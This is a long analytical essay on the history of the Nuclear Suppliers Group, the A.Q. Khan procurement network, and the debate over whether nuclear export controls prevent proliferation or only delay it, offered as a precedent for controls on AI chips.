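# The Nuclear Suppliers Group as a Precedent for AI Chip Controls

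## What the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls and how it was built

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) is an association of 48 governments that agree on common rules, known as supplier controls, for exporting nuclear materials, equipment and know-how. The rules are meant to keep civilian trade from helping other states build nuclear weapons. Researchers in AI governance cite the NSG in debates about limiting exports of advanced AI chips because it provides half a century of evidence on what happens when the states that make a dangerous technology try to agree on who may have it.

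### What the group controls

A nuclear weapon needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and civilian industry can produce both. Gas centrifuges, which spin at high speed to enrich uranium for power station fuel, can also enrich it further for weapons. Plutonium forms inside a reactor's uranium fuel, and a reprocessing plant separates it out. A state that imports a reactor, an enrichment plant or a reprocessing plant for peaceful reasons therefore acquires much of what a weapons programme needs.

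On 18 May 1974, India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied. India had promised its suppliers that it would keep to peaceful uses, but no one could check. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that nuclear material stays in civilian use by inspecting sites and accounting for the material, a system known as safeguards. The export-control scholar Ian J. Stewart explains in *Finally a functional regime* (2025) that CIRUS had no safeguards, partly because Canada had agreed to the transfer before the IAEA existed.

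The NSG now controls two kinds of goods. Its trigger list covers items especially designed or prepared for nuclear use, such as reactors, centrifuge plants and the technology to build them. Exporting one of these items triggers a requirement for IAEA safeguards in the receiving state. A separate list covers dual-use goods, such as certain machine tools and lasers, which have both industrial and weapons uses. NSG negotiators in the 1970s called dual-use goods "grey areas".

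The hardest argument in the group's history was over how much inspectors should see. Full-scope safeguards let them inspect all of a state's nuclear activities, while a narrower rule covers only the imported item and what it produces. Under the narrower rule, a state could import one reactor under safeguards, use what its engineers learned from it to build a second, and run that one without inspectors.

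### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty left open

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in March 1970, restricted nuclear exports before India's test. Article III.2 forbids parties to supply nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process, use or produce it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless safeguards apply. The article did not specify which equipment met that description, so fifteen states met informally in Vienna between 1971 and 1974 to work it out, chaired by the Swiss professor Claude Zangger (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). The group, known as the Zangger Committee, produced the first trigger list and still exists, with 39 members.

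Officials in Washington had doubts about this arrangement even before May 1974. The treaty article covers material and equipment but not technology, so a company could sell the design of an enrichment plant without breaking it. The NSG's current chair country was still making this point in May 2026, when Tropepi (2026), in *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi*, told the NPT review conference that the article covers neither design information nor dual-use equipment. The officials in Washington worried more about France, a major exporter that had refused to sign the NPT and stayed out of the Zangger Committee. According to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014), a March 1974 report for the National Security Council warned that other suppliers might ignore the committee's list if they expected France to undercut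 them by selling without safeguards. Charles Van Doren, a senior American arms control official, later told the British that it might have been wiser not to tie the committee's conclusions to the treaty.

### Kissinger's meetings and the London guidelines

On 12 July 1974, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger met with his staff to work out a response to India. The State Department's transcript, *The Secretary's Analytic Staff Meeting* (1974), shows how little the participants hoped to achieve. Kissinger was willing to assume that the spread of nuclear weapons was probably inevitable, but he still wanted to slow it down. Fred Iklé, who headed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, described the aim as "getting a delay -- ten to fifteen years". Another official estimated that a country with an American reactor would depend on American fuel and expertise for about fifteen years, after which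 assurances would become "very watery".

Kissinger drew two tasks from this. Sellers had to insist on the same safeguards, or they would end up bidding against each other with ever weaker ones. They also had to promise not to step in when another supplier cut off a customer for breaking the rules. Both are the tasks of a supplier cartel, a group of exporting states that agree on common limits so that no member undercuts the others. He suggested a conference of supplier countries, and at a second meeting on 2 August he decided to go ahead, beginning with approaches to Moscow and Paris, as the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *The Secretary's Analytical Staff Meeting on Non-Proliferation* (1974) records. (Stewart dates the idea to 31 July, which is the date of a memo that prepared Kissinger for the August meeting.)

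The United States, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada, Japan and the Soviet Union met in London in April 1975. The Soviet Union was a Cold War adversary of all the others, but it had co-sponsored the NPT, kept to nonproliferation norms in its own dealings, and agreed to attend months before France did. French diplomats feared joining what looked like a cartel of nuclear "haves". West Germany and Japan were unlikely to take part without France, so Kissinger gave the French foreign minister the assurances he wanted: the group would decide by consensus, leave existing contracts alone, and keep its meetings informal and confidential. The National Security Archive, a research organisation that gets government records declassified, concludes that this limited the group to what its least willing member would accept, and that Kissinger had no alternative if he wanted France to take part.

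The seven agreed on their guidelines in November 1975. Their two-page trigger list built on the Zangger Committee's list and added technology, including the know-how to run a centrifuge plant. An exporter of listed items was to obtain the buyer's assurance that it would not make nuclear explosives, and to require IAEA safeguards and physical protection for the items. Exporters were to show "restraint" with enrichment and reprocessing technology, and a buyer could not use an imported plant to enrich uranium above 20% without the supplier's consent. The guidelines applied only to sales to states without nuclear weapons, because the nuclear powers did not want their own programmes restricted. George Vest, a State Department official who worked on the negotiations, told Kissinger that the guidelines closed many loopholes but could not stop a country from developing the technology on its own.

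By 1977 eight more European states had joined, from both sides of the Cold War. In September of that year the group agreed to publish its guidelines, because exporting companies needed to know the rules, newspapers had reported on the talks, and developing countries suspected a secret cartel. The IAEA issued the guidelines in February 1978 as information circular INFCIRC/254, the number they still carry.

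### France's refusal and the long pause

The published guidelines did not require full-scope safeguards. Before the September 1975 meeting, British officials counted four of the seven governments in favour and two more ready to follow if France did, which left France as the only obstacle. France regarded the NPT as discriminatory and had declined to join it, and its diplomats saw full-scope safeguards as a way to impose the treaty's obligations on countries that had made the same choice. They also told the British that they did not want a nuclear version of CoCom, the Western allies' Cold War committee for controlling exports to the Soviet bloc, in which each member could veto another's sales. France tightened its own safeguards in the same period and was willing to harmonise rules so that no supplier gained a commercial advantage from looser ones, but it would go no further.

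British officials looked for a way round this with a scheme they called "contamination". Any facility that handled safeguarded material would come under safeguards too, so inspection would gradually spread through a buyer's nuclear industry. No version of it was agreed. Kissinger declined to isolate the French, and the Canadians, who had pushed hardest for full-scope safeguards, gave way.

President Carter's administration reversed Kissinger's position in 1977 and lobbied for full-scope safeguards. By then West Germany was opposed as well, and France talked of leaving. Carter cared most about stopping reprocessing, which he pursued through a separate international study of the nuclear fuel cycle. Joseph Nye, who ran Carter's nonproliferation policy, told Stewart decades later that the study had kicked the full-scope question "into the long grass". France argued that further meetings would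 make developing countries suspicious again. Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union wanted to keep meeting, but after the session of 20–21 September 1977 the full group did not meet again until March 1991.

The guidelines remained in force throughout, but there was no forum for extending them to dual-use goods, which Pakistan was already buying for its centrifuges. In 1981, Britain proposed controlling centrifuge components through the Zangger Committee instead. The results were narrow because the committee's mandate covered only items specially designed for nuclear use.

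### The reforms of 1991–92

The discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme after the Gulf War brought the group back together, in The Hague. Iraq, a party to the NPT, had bought dual-use items that the guidelines did not cover and used them to make items on the trigger list. Carlton Thorne, who chaired the working group on dual-use controls, later cautioned that governments had known about the problem for years and that the war provided the support for acting on it. The main obstacle also disappeared around this time. France had told other governments by March 1991 that it would accept full-scope safeguards, and it joined the NPT in August 1992.

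At a meeting in Warsaw that ended on 3 April 1992, members made full-scope safeguards a condition of significant new nuclear exports to states without nuclear weapons. (Some accounts date this condition to 1995, when the IAEA published the revised guidelines.) They also adopted a dual-use list with its own guidelines and agreed to notify one another whenever they refused a licence for a dual-use item. Before approving a similar sale, a member must consult the government that refused, but it may then approve the sale. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy organisation, calls this a "no undercut" policy, which slightly overstates what the governments agreed to.

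Most histories treat these reforms as improvements to a regime that dates from the 1970s. The NSG itself celebrated its fiftieth anniversary in 2025. Hibbs, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, likewise writes in *Strengthening Legitimacy and Political Will for Nuclear Trade Controls* (2013) that the group arose after India's test and issued guidelines in 1978 that went beyond the NPT. Stewart, who worked through newly opened British government files, argues that the 1970s regime was incomplete. It had produced a list and some limited conditions of supply, but it had no agreement on full-scope safeguards or dual-use goods, no system for exchanging information about suspicious purchases, and no plan to meet again. In his view, the NSG became a functional regime only in 1991–92.

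The National Security Archive's account also describes the halt in meetings and the missing dual-use controls, so the sources largely agree on what happened. But the date when the regime became complete matters for judging supplier controls by their results. If it was complete by 1978, then Pakistan and Iraq made their purchases in the following decade despite it, whereas if Stewart is right, those purchases mostly show what happens when suppliers stop meeting.

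Stewart also thinks that if the group had kept meeting, it would probably have become the main forum for controlling the dual-use goods those countries wanted. This is more doubtful, partly because of his own findings. British officials avoided the group in Pakistan's case because they did not want to give Moscow an opening to exploit, and because France preferred informal approaches. Both reasons would have applied equally to a group that met every year.

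### How the group works now

The NSG is not based on a treaty. The group describes how it works in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). Members decide by consensus at an annual plenary. The guidelines are not legally binding, and each government applies them through its own export laws and decides its own licence applications. The group has no secretariat or general budget. Japan's mission in Vienna handles the paperwork, the United States runs the information-sharing system, and Germany hosts the website. No body exists to punish a member that breaks the rules. In 2013, Hibbs complained that Russia had exported power reactors to India, and China had later exported them to Pakistan, out of line with the guidelines. He urged members to hold each other to account.

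Members have kept extending the rules. In 1994 they adopted a principle that exporters should refuse a sale that might contribute to proliferation, even if the buyer meets every formal condition. In 2004 they added "catch-all" controls, which let a government stop the export of an unlisted item that may be meant for a weapons programme.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Participants* page lists 48 governments, including China, which joined in 2004, and names Argentina as chair for 2025–26. Recent work has been mostly technical. In 2024 members finished a five-year review of enrichment technology and decided that the rules for it needed no change. In 2025 they adjusted the temperature range for controlled turboexpanders, a type of turbine that cools gas. The IAEA published the latest versions of both lists on 21 April 2026, according to slides presented the following month (Nuclear Suppliers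 Group, 2026). Governments may adopt changes as soon as the plenary agrees on them or wait for the IAEA to publish them, which it does every three years, so members can be using different lists in the meantime.

### The waiver for India

The full-scope condition of 1992 shut India out of most nuclear trade because India had nuclear weapons, remained outside the NPT and kept part of its programme closed to inspectors. In July 2005 the United States and India announced that they would pursue civil nuclear cooperation, for which Washington needed the group's consent. Members met in Vienna on 4–6 September 2008 to consider an American draft and adopted it by consensus, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Public Statement* (2008) reports. They waived the full-scope condition for India alone, allowing members to sell it trigger list items for civilian facilities under IAEA safeguards. In return,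 India committed to separate its civilian sites from its military ones, accept additional inspection arrangements at the civilian sites, and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests.

Any one of the 45 members at the time could have blocked this. According to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), which campaigns for disarmament, six governments had openly opposed it. WILPF accused the United States of strong-arming them. According to the Arms Control Association, some members wanted an explicit ban on selling India enrichment and reprocessing technology, and the United States helped talk them out of it by pointing to stricter general rules then under negotiation, which were expected to exclude India anyway.

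Defenders of the waiver can say that it brought more of India's reactors under inspection. But the United States had created the group in response to India's nuclear test, and the group later exempted India at the United States' request. Hibbs argues that the waiver broke the link between the NSG's rules and the NPT, and that the group therefore lost some legitimacy among developing countries that had accepted the treaty's restrictions.

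India has used the opening. In July 2026 Australia, a member of the group, agreed to sell it uranium (Dutta, 2026, *Australia Finally Agrees to Sell Uranium to India After 12 Years*). India has had more difficulty joining the group. The former Indian diplomat Rakesh Sood describes how its bid caused a stand-off at the 2016 plenary in Seoul. In June 2026 the Indian government was still collecting statements of support for membership, most recently from Slovakia.

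## How Pakistan and the A.Q. Khan network got past supplier controls

Leakage is the spread of a technology despite supplier controls. A state has four ways to get nuclear technology that suppliers withhold, and each calls for a different remedy.

- It can buy goods that no list covers. Pakistan did this in the 1970s with inverters, which can control the speed of centrifuges. Suppliers can add such goods to a list or use catch-all controls.
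- It can buy listed goods and hide where they are going, through a front company or a false statement of their use. In 1984 American agents caught Nazir Ahmed Vaid trying to smuggle nuclear triggers out of Houston, a case covered in the National Security Archive's *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985*. Longer lists do not help here. Suppliers need customs checks, shared intelligence and prosecutions.
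- It can turn to a supplier that the group's rules do not bind. China, which joined only in 2004, appears to have given Pakistan a warhead design in the early 1980s. Exemptions such as the 2008 waiver for India have a similar effect. The remedies are wider membership, export laws in every country that can make the goods, and fewer exemptions.
- It can make the goods at home, as Pakistan did with centrifuges copied from European designs. Suppliers can guard their designs and withhold materials and machine tools, but they cannot license what a foreign factory makes for its own government, and evidence gathered by the nuclear scholar R. Scott Kemp suggests that some states need little outside help.

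### The inverter case

In 1976 British officials learned that Pakistan wanted to buy inverters from Emerson, an American-owned manufacturer in Swindon, for an ordnance factory in Rawalpindi. Inverters have common industrial uses, for example in lifts, but some types also suit centrifuges. The officials suspected Pakistan's were for an enrichment plant. They saw no way under British law to stop the export, so they let it go ahead, according to a British note attached to Locke's *UK Inquiry on Exports of Inverters to Pakistan* (1978).

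The British wrote that note in March 1978, when Emerson had a second enquiry from Pakistan and was competing for the order with an American and a West German firm. They asked Washington whether the NSG's trigger list covered inverters. Allen Locke of the State Department thought inverters might fall within the spirit of the list, if not its letter. He also told the British that the United States had no information about Pakistani work on centrifuges.

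The NSG's long pause, which Stewart blames for the slow response, explains only part of the delay. The group met several times between the first order and September 1977, but according to Stewart its members never seriously discussed dual-use goods. From 1978, though, Britain had no forum in which to raise the problem. It could only change its own law and ask other governments one at a time to do the same.

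Some in London doubted that either step was worth taking. The writer of a letter summarised in *Page 159 from FCO 372113* (2023), part of an online collection of British government files, objected that officials would need a great deal of information about end uses to license such an ordinary product. Several countries made inverters, and even if all of them refused Pakistan, the result might only be a delay. Trade Secretary Edmund Dell told the Foreign Secretary in October 1978 that his misgivings were as strong as ever, but that he would accept controls because he saw no other practicable way to stop the export. (Stewart calls the writer an official, but his footnote names Dell.)

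The government also had conflicting advice on whether Pakistan could make its own inverters. According to a paper summarised in *Pages 125-129 from FCO 372113* (2023), Pakistan already had similar inverters from an earlier contract, engineers trained to repair them, and enough design information to have an ordinary electronics firm build more. The same paper contains warnings about job losses at Emerson, so its technical argument may have been made for commercial reasons. According to another note, summarised in *Page 86 from FCO 372113* (2023), Pakistan would need much longer to learn to make inverters than to buy them.

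If Britain acted alone, Pakistan could move the order to another country and Emerson would lose the business for nothing. The Department of Industry therefore sorted possible suppliers into groups. Stewart lists the United States, West Germany, the Netherlands, France and Switzerland as known makers of inverters, and Canada, Japan, Australia, Austria, Sweden and Italy as countries that could probably make them. Britain planned to approach all of these countries except Australia at the same time, according to *Pages 99-105 from FCO 372113* (2023). It left out a third group, which included the Soviet Union, China, India and Israel. Stewart also puts Spain in this group, but the Wilson Center's *U.S. and British Combined to Delay Pakistani Nuclear Weapons Program in 1978-1981* describes a November 1978 cable in which the British ambassador apparently raised inverters with the Spanish government.

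British controls on inverters took effect on 9 November 1978, as a minister confirmed in Hansard (*HC Deb 11 July 1979 vol 970 c200W*, 1979). The MP Frank Allaun, who had been asking about the sale for a year, said that a third of the order had already gone to Pakistan. The minister did not address the claim. According to *Page 9 from FCO 372113* (2023), the previous government had described an August 1978 shipment as a common industrial power supply, unrelated to the contract. Allaun maintained that the shipment had proved relevant to Pakistan's weapons programme.

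The United States sent its own warning about Pakistan to twelve governments that November. Most promised to act, but a West German diplomat insisted that his country's controls were already more than adequate, although Pakistan had made significant purchases there. Swedish officials worried about controlling goods that were not on the trigger list. Until the dual-use list of 1992, controls on such goods depended on repeated diplomatic talks and on how much each government cared. West Germany tightened its inverter controls only after repeated American approaches in 1979. The United States also had to weigh its pressure on Pakistan itself against the war in Afghanistan, as the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program* recounts.

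These approaches stopped some shipments. Williamson (1981), in *Report on Diplomatic Actions Taken Concerning Foreign, Nuclear-Related Supplies to Pakistan*, counted about 300 approaches in three years and estimated that they had delayed Pakistan's enrichment programme by about two years. France blocked 9,000 of the 10,000 centrifuge bellows that one firm had agreed to supply, and Switzerland seized about 500 rotors, the spinning part of a centrifuge. Williamson worked for the agency that had initiated nearly all the approaches, so he was assessing his colleagues' work, but his examples are specific. He also reported that Pakistan had responded with more elaborate purchasing schemes, using cover organisations in Europe, Canada and the Middle East. Pakistan also turned to making things itself, which was a stated aim of the American campaign because it would tie up Pakistan's few skilled engineers.

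### From buying to selling

Pakistan knew what to buy because of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. In the early 1970s he worked for a Dutch laboratory under contract to URENCO, the enrichment consortium of Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands. Jack Boureston wrote in Nuclear Engineering International in 2004 that Khan gained access to classified centrifuge designs in 1974 and had obtained several by the time he left for Pakistan in 1975. A veteran of the programme told Boureston that the Dutch let Khan see so much because they were in a hurry to set up a German machine.

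Khan also knew which European companies supplied URENCO, and he bought from them. Stewart dates Pakistan's first working centrifuges to 1978, the year Britain finally controlled exports of inverters. Khan later claimed his plant was producing weapon-grade uranium by 1982, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

Khan then used the same contacts to sell nuclear technology. Iran received centrifuge blueprints and components in 1987. Iraq turned down an offer in 1990 because its officials suspected a trap. Khan's associate B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, told Malaysian police that he had sent Iran two containers of used centrifuges in 1994 or 1995 for about $3 million in cash (Inspector General of Police, 2004). The sales to North Korea are the least documented. In *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* (2005), Albright and Hinderstein thought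 there was strong evidence that the country had received designs and a few sample centrifuges, though it denied having a centrifuge programme at the time.

Accounts disagree about when Libya became a customer. Tahir remembered a first meeting in 1997, but members of the network later told the IAEA about earlier contacts. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008) dates the first to January 1984, when a Libyan official declined Khan's offer because the country lacked the people and industry to use it. Libya agreed to a deal around 1990, but a UN embargo in 1992 delayed it and much of the equipment stayed in Dubai. Libya returned to the network in 1995, received its first complete centrifuges in 1997, and from 2000 ordered parts for 10,000 of a more advanced type.

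Much of this order went to workshops that had never made centrifuges. In Malaysia, Tahir approached Scomi Precision Engineering, a company with about 30 permanent staff, and said the order was for the oil and gas industry. A Swiss engineer, Urs Tinner, supervised the work. He took back the drawings as each part was finished and erased the copies on the company's computers, saying he was protecting trade secrets. The factory bought 300 tonnes of aluminium, which no control list covered, from the Singapore subsidiary of a German firm. It sent the parts to Dubai in four shipments between December 2002 and August 2003.

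The police concluded that the managers had not known what they were making and had broken no Malaysian law, since none covered such parts. The police had an obvious interest in clearing a Malaysian company. But Malaysian nuclear experts could not positively identify the parts as centrifuge components from photographs the police showed them, which makes the managers' ignorance easier to believe.

American intelligence had partly penetrated the network by 2000. On 4 October 2003, authorities in the Italian port of Taranto searched the German-owned ship BBC China and seized five containers of these parts bound for Libya. They missed one container, which reached Libya in March 2004, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement of the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2004). Libya had announced on 19 December 2003 that it was giving up its weapons programme,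 and it reported the late delivery itself. According to Arms Control Today, the Bush administration said the seizure had contributed to Libya's decision.

### What the Pakistani state knew

Pakistan arrested Khan in early 2004. He confessed to the sales, said he had acted without the government's knowledge, and received a conditional pardon. Pakistan did not let the IAEA interview him. Albright and Hinderstein reported that many experts doubted his account and thought it was meant to spare the government embarrassment. Mishra (2006), writing for an Indian defence institute, argued in *Closure of the Pakistan-Based A. Q. Khan Network Case* that the way Pakistan closed the case concealed how far state agencies were involved.

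Tahir told the police that, according to Khan, uranium and complete centrifuges had gone to Libya by air directly from Pakistan. Khan probably could not have moved such cargo without some officials noticing, but Tahir's account is second-hand testimony from a man under investigation, and it does not show who approved the flights. Official involvement may also have varied between deals. Hassan Abbas, a scholar who once served in the Pakistani police, argues in Quartz's *For Islam and against America* that the Iran, Libya and North Korea deals involved different people with different motives.

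### The international response

President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative on 31 May 2003. Participating governments agree to use their existing legal powers to stop and search shipments they suspect of carrying weapons technology. The initiative began four months before the BBC China seizure, though it is sometimes described as a response to it, and American officials later disagreed about whether the seizure was one of its operations. Such searches can stop diverted goods only if someone knows which ship to search.

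UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted on 28 April 2004, requires every UN member to maintain export controls and to make proliferation by private parties a crime. It therefore covers countries like Malaysia that can make sensitive parts but do not belong to the NSG. In *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008) considered the resolution important but hard to implement, especially for states with few resources. Malaysia did not pass a comprehensive law on strategic exports until 2010.

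### Did the controls fail in principle, or only in coverage?

One reading of this history is that supplier controls cannot work, because a determined buyer who finds one route closed will take another. Pakistan's behaviour after 1978 fits this reading well. Stewart instead attributes the failure to incomplete controls. The first inverter order supports his view, since Britain suspected the purpose but had no law to apply. The blocked shipments of 1979–81 also support it, because they suggest that governments could stop a sale when they had the information and the will.

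Libya's case is hard to reconcile with Stewart's reading. Libya placed its main order in 2000, eight years after the 1992 reforms, yet the IAEA traced the manufacture and shipping of the parts to entities in thirteen countries, eight of which, including Germany, Switzerland and Japan, belonged to the NSG. Gaps in coverage can explain the Malaysian factory and the transit trade through Dubai, but not why the network could also operate inside member states. If weak enforcement also counts as a gap in coverage, no case could count against Stewart's claim, because any failure of the controls could be attributed to poor enforcement.

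How little Libya obtained is evidence against the view that controls made no difference. After about twenty years of trying, it had no complete cascade, the linked group of centrifuges needed for enrichment. The parts it received for the 10,000 advanced centrifuges included no rotating parts, which are among the hardest to make. A South African workshop had tried to make the rotors and failed. If controls had made no difference, the network would probably have bought rotors from experienced European firms, as Pakistan had tried to do in Switzerland. The controls probably pushed the network towards less capable manufacturers, though no source establishes this directly.

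Still, Albright and Hinderstein estimated that Libya could have assembled the plant in another four or five years if no one had exposed the network. Libya had also ordered a workshop in which it might have made missing parts itself. Intelligence work and a political decision in Tripoli ended the programme, rather than supplier controls.

Libya was also technically weak. A foreign expert helped its technicians from the early 1980s until 1992, but they did not produce a working centrifuge. Pakistan, which started from similar designs, had working machines about three years after Khan returned. But Pakistan had better engineers and did much of its buying before the relevant controls existed, so the comparison cannot show how much of Libya's failure was due to the controls.

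## Do supplier controls stop proliferation or only delay it?

Supplier controls might prevent a state from getting nuclear weapons, delay it, or only make the attempt more expensive. These are separate claims, and people often use evidence for one to support another. The NSG's founders mostly aimed at delay, and Iklé hoped for ten to fifteen years. A National Academies text, written when there were five declared nuclear powers, likewise held that technical controls alone can delay a determined state but not stop it. The claim that controls make the attempt more expensive is more modest. In *Beyond Nonproliferation*, Ellis (2001) thought that traditional measures had little effect on sales by Russia, China and North Korea, though they might sometimes slow a buyer's programme, make it more expensive or politically damaging, or stigmatise it.

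### Kemp's case against relying on controls

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT who once advised the State Department on nonproliferation, doubts that controls can do even this much against the simplest centrifuges. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he argues that nearly any state could now build a basic gas centrifuge without foreign help or controlled goods. He makes the same case at length, from four premises, in a chapter of Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014), a US Army War College volume.

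The centrifuge is old and its design is public. Soviet engineers and captured German and Austrian scientists perfected it in 1953. One of the captives, Gernot Zippe, later rebuilt it in the United States under a government contract, and the Atomic Energy Commission released his reports. The US government then persuaded other Western governments to classify their centrifuge research, but it was too late, and nine countries had successful programmes within a decade.

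A small team can develop a simple centrifuge. The American and British programmes that began in 1960 never had more than 15 technical staff each and used ordinary metalworking equipment, yet they had designs ready for mass production in about 15 months. Australia's programme was the slowest on record, taking almost six years, but it never employed more than six people. Programmes with known dates took an average of 25 months, give or take 11. Kemp estimates that about 5,000 simple machines could enrich enough uranium for one weapon a year, and that the machines might cost less than $10 million in 2012 prices. That cost estimate is based on a German firm's 1959 price and excludes the building, piping and control systems, which could cost more than the centrifuges.

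Export controls mostly do not cover what is needed to build a simple centrifuge. For example, they cover finished rotor tubes but not the unshaped material used to make them. They also cover the inverters that Britain tried to keep from Pakistan in 1978, but Britain's own programme had powered its first centrifuges with hi-fi amplifiers instead.

Centrifuge plants are hard to find because they are small and use little electricity. The Soviet Union opened its first one in 1957, and the United States learned of it only after the Soviet collapse. American intelligence also missed Iraq's programme until Iraq disclosed it in 1991, and Libya's for about 16 years. This difficulty weakens catch-all controls in particular, because a government can refuse to export an unlisted item only if it already suspects the buyer.

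Kemp concludes that policy should turn to the reasons states want nuclear weapons. He suggests security guarantees for threatened states and faster disarmament by the nuclear powers, so that the weapons lose their prestige. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he wants governments to reconsider how much effort they put into export controls, though he does not propose abolishing them.

### What the centrifuge histories can support

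Kemp's main evidence is that of the 20 countries that have acquired centrifuges, 17 started with simple machines, and 14 brought those machines, without foreign assistance, to a level suitable for making weapons. He adds that these 14 needed such modest staff and equipment that many or most developing countries could now do the same.

This result depends partly on how Kemp coded the cases. He describes all twenty countries as successes, so the count can't be used to estimate how often attempts fail, and he himself warns against drawing lessons only from cases chosen for their outcome. His phrase "without foreign assistance" also allows for a good deal of help. Almost all the programmes that began after 1960 worked from Zippe's published reports. Kemp uses Britain as an example of independent development, although he also records that the United States deliberately gave Britain the technology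 in 1960. He counts a country as successful once it has a machine fit for production, which is still some way from a working plant and further from a bomb.

The countries that started centrifuge programmes after Zippe's reports came out were Israel, France, China, Australia, Sweden, Italy, India, Japan and Brazil. Most were industrialised, and the poorer ones had large scientific establishments. Their histories are therefore good evidence that a competent state can build a centrifuge, but the broader claim that "nearly any state" can do so depends on the small size of the teams and on later improvements in machine tools and public information. Budgets and staff numbers are missing for most of the programmes, so it is hard to tell whether the task was easy or the programmes were well supported.

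American officials had worried about the same thing much earlier. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* describes their estimate that a non-industrial country such as Cuba or Egypt would need about eight years and help from a more advanced country, and would struggle to keep the plant completely secret. Kemp can reply that the technology gap has narrowed since then, and it has, but the predictions about outside help and secrecy fit Libya rather well.

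Kemp accepts part of this. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he said that the hard part now is running a research programme, that Libya and possibly Iraq had failed at it, and that technology barriers can make such internal weaknesses worse. This is a significant concession, because it gives controls a role against badly run governments, which have often wanted nuclear weapons. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, praised the article but thought that controls still make a proliferator's task harder. John Carlson, who used to run Australia's safeguards office, goes further in *The Nuclear Fuel Cycle and Horizontal Proliferation in the Asia-Pacific Region* (2021), calling the difficulty of enrichment and reprocessing a major obstacle to proliferation even now.

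Kemp's claim that centrifuge plants lack the heat signature that gives reactors away also needs qualifying. The political scientist Alexander Montgomery points out in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that heat probably did reveal North Korea's covert enrichment site at Kangson.

### Does outside help make the difference?

If Kemp is right, foreign help should matter less than most people assume. He argues that Pakistan and Iran had programmes before the help arrived and would almost certainly have succeeded alone. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, a presentation, by contrast treats Pakistan, Iran and North Korea as states that turned to illicit procurement because they could not make centrifuges themselves. Neither side can prove what Pakistan and Iran would have achieved without help, since both countries received it.

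The political scientist Matthew Kroenig uses the term "sensitive nuclear assistance" for cases in which one state gives another enrichment technology, reprocessing technology or weapon designs. He counts at least fourteen such transfers between 1958 and 2002. At an event with Kroenig, Carnegie (2010) took as its premise that states seeking nuclear weapons rarely build their programmes alone. It considered help from other states especially worrying because states have expertise and can undermine export controls. On this view, a supplier cartel addresses the right problem but can do little to stop a government that has decided to help a friendly state get nuclear weapons.

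Montgomery accepts Kroenig's count but doubts that the transfers achieved much. Blueprints and parts do not include the practical knowledge of the people who designed them, and a buyer may lack the industry or the management to use what it gets. He cites work by Jacques Hymans and others finding that personalist regimes seem to pursue nuclear weapons more often than other governments but succeed less often, because they run their programmes badly.

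His main example is A.Q. Khan. The design Khan took from URENCO was complicated, the plans were incomplete, and Pakistan gave up work on a simpler machine to pursue it. Kemp estimates that the resulting centrifuge took six years to complete, against an average of about two for simple machines built independently. (Stewart's date of 1978 for Pakistan's first working centrifuges does not contradict this, since a first working machine is not a finished design.)

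Montgomery concludes from this that the spread of centrifuges was, on balance, a success for nonproliferation. That seems too strong. It assumes that the countries using Khan's designs would otherwise have built simpler machines themselves, which is plausible for Pakistan but not for Libya, given its technical weakness. Montgomery also accepts that Khan's designs probably enlarged North Korea's arsenal, though its first test used plutonium.

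Foreign help is sometimes bad, but Kemp identifies two countries, Iraq and South Africa, whose programmes clearly moved faster because of it. In both, experienced German engineers gave sound and timely advice, which controls on goods would not have stopped.

### How delay can become prevention

Delay can prevent proliferation, because a weapons programme that takes longer is more likely to be abandoned before it finishes. The government may fall, a war may break out, allies may apply pressure, or leaders may decide to spend the money elsewhere. Suppose, for illustration, that a programme has a 5% chance of being abandoned each year. If it needs 8 years to finish, its chance of finishing is 0.95^8, or about 66%. If controls lengthen the programme to 14 years, the chance falls to about 49%. In this example, the controls prevent about one programme in six from producing a weapon, even though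 they don't make a weapon impossible.

 (That is one in six of all programmes; of those that would have finished in 8 years, controls stop about one in four.)

The result depends heavily on the yearly chance of abandonment, as these invented figures show:

| Chance of abandonment each year | Chance of finishing an 8-year programme | Chance of finishing a 14-year programme |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 87% |
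| 5% | 66% | 49% |
| 10% | 43% | 23% |

Nobody knows the real rate at which governments give up, and it surely differs between countries and over time. For a government that will never give up, the rate is zero and delay only postpones the weapon. Pakistan was probably close to that. At a rate of 5% a year, the two-year delay that Williamson credited to American diplomacy would have cut Pakistan's chance of finishing by about a tenth, and it finished anyway. Libya was at the high end. Montgomery suggests that it may have wanted its programme partly as a bargaining chip, and a few more years can decide the outcome for a government like that.

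Delay may also affect whether a government abandons its program. Repeated failures could persuade it to quit, but it might find quitting harder after spending ten years and a lot of money.

### When denial drives a state to build at home

Controls can also backfire under the same arithmetic. Suppose that denial again stretches a programme from 8 years to 14, this time by pushing the state to build everything itself, in secret. Other governments are then less likely to find the programme and apply pressure, so the yearly chance of abandonment falls from 5% to 2%. The chance of finishing is about 75%, compared with 66% without controls. On these assumptions, controls make finishing more likely whenever secrecy pushes the yearly chance of abandonment below about 2.9%.

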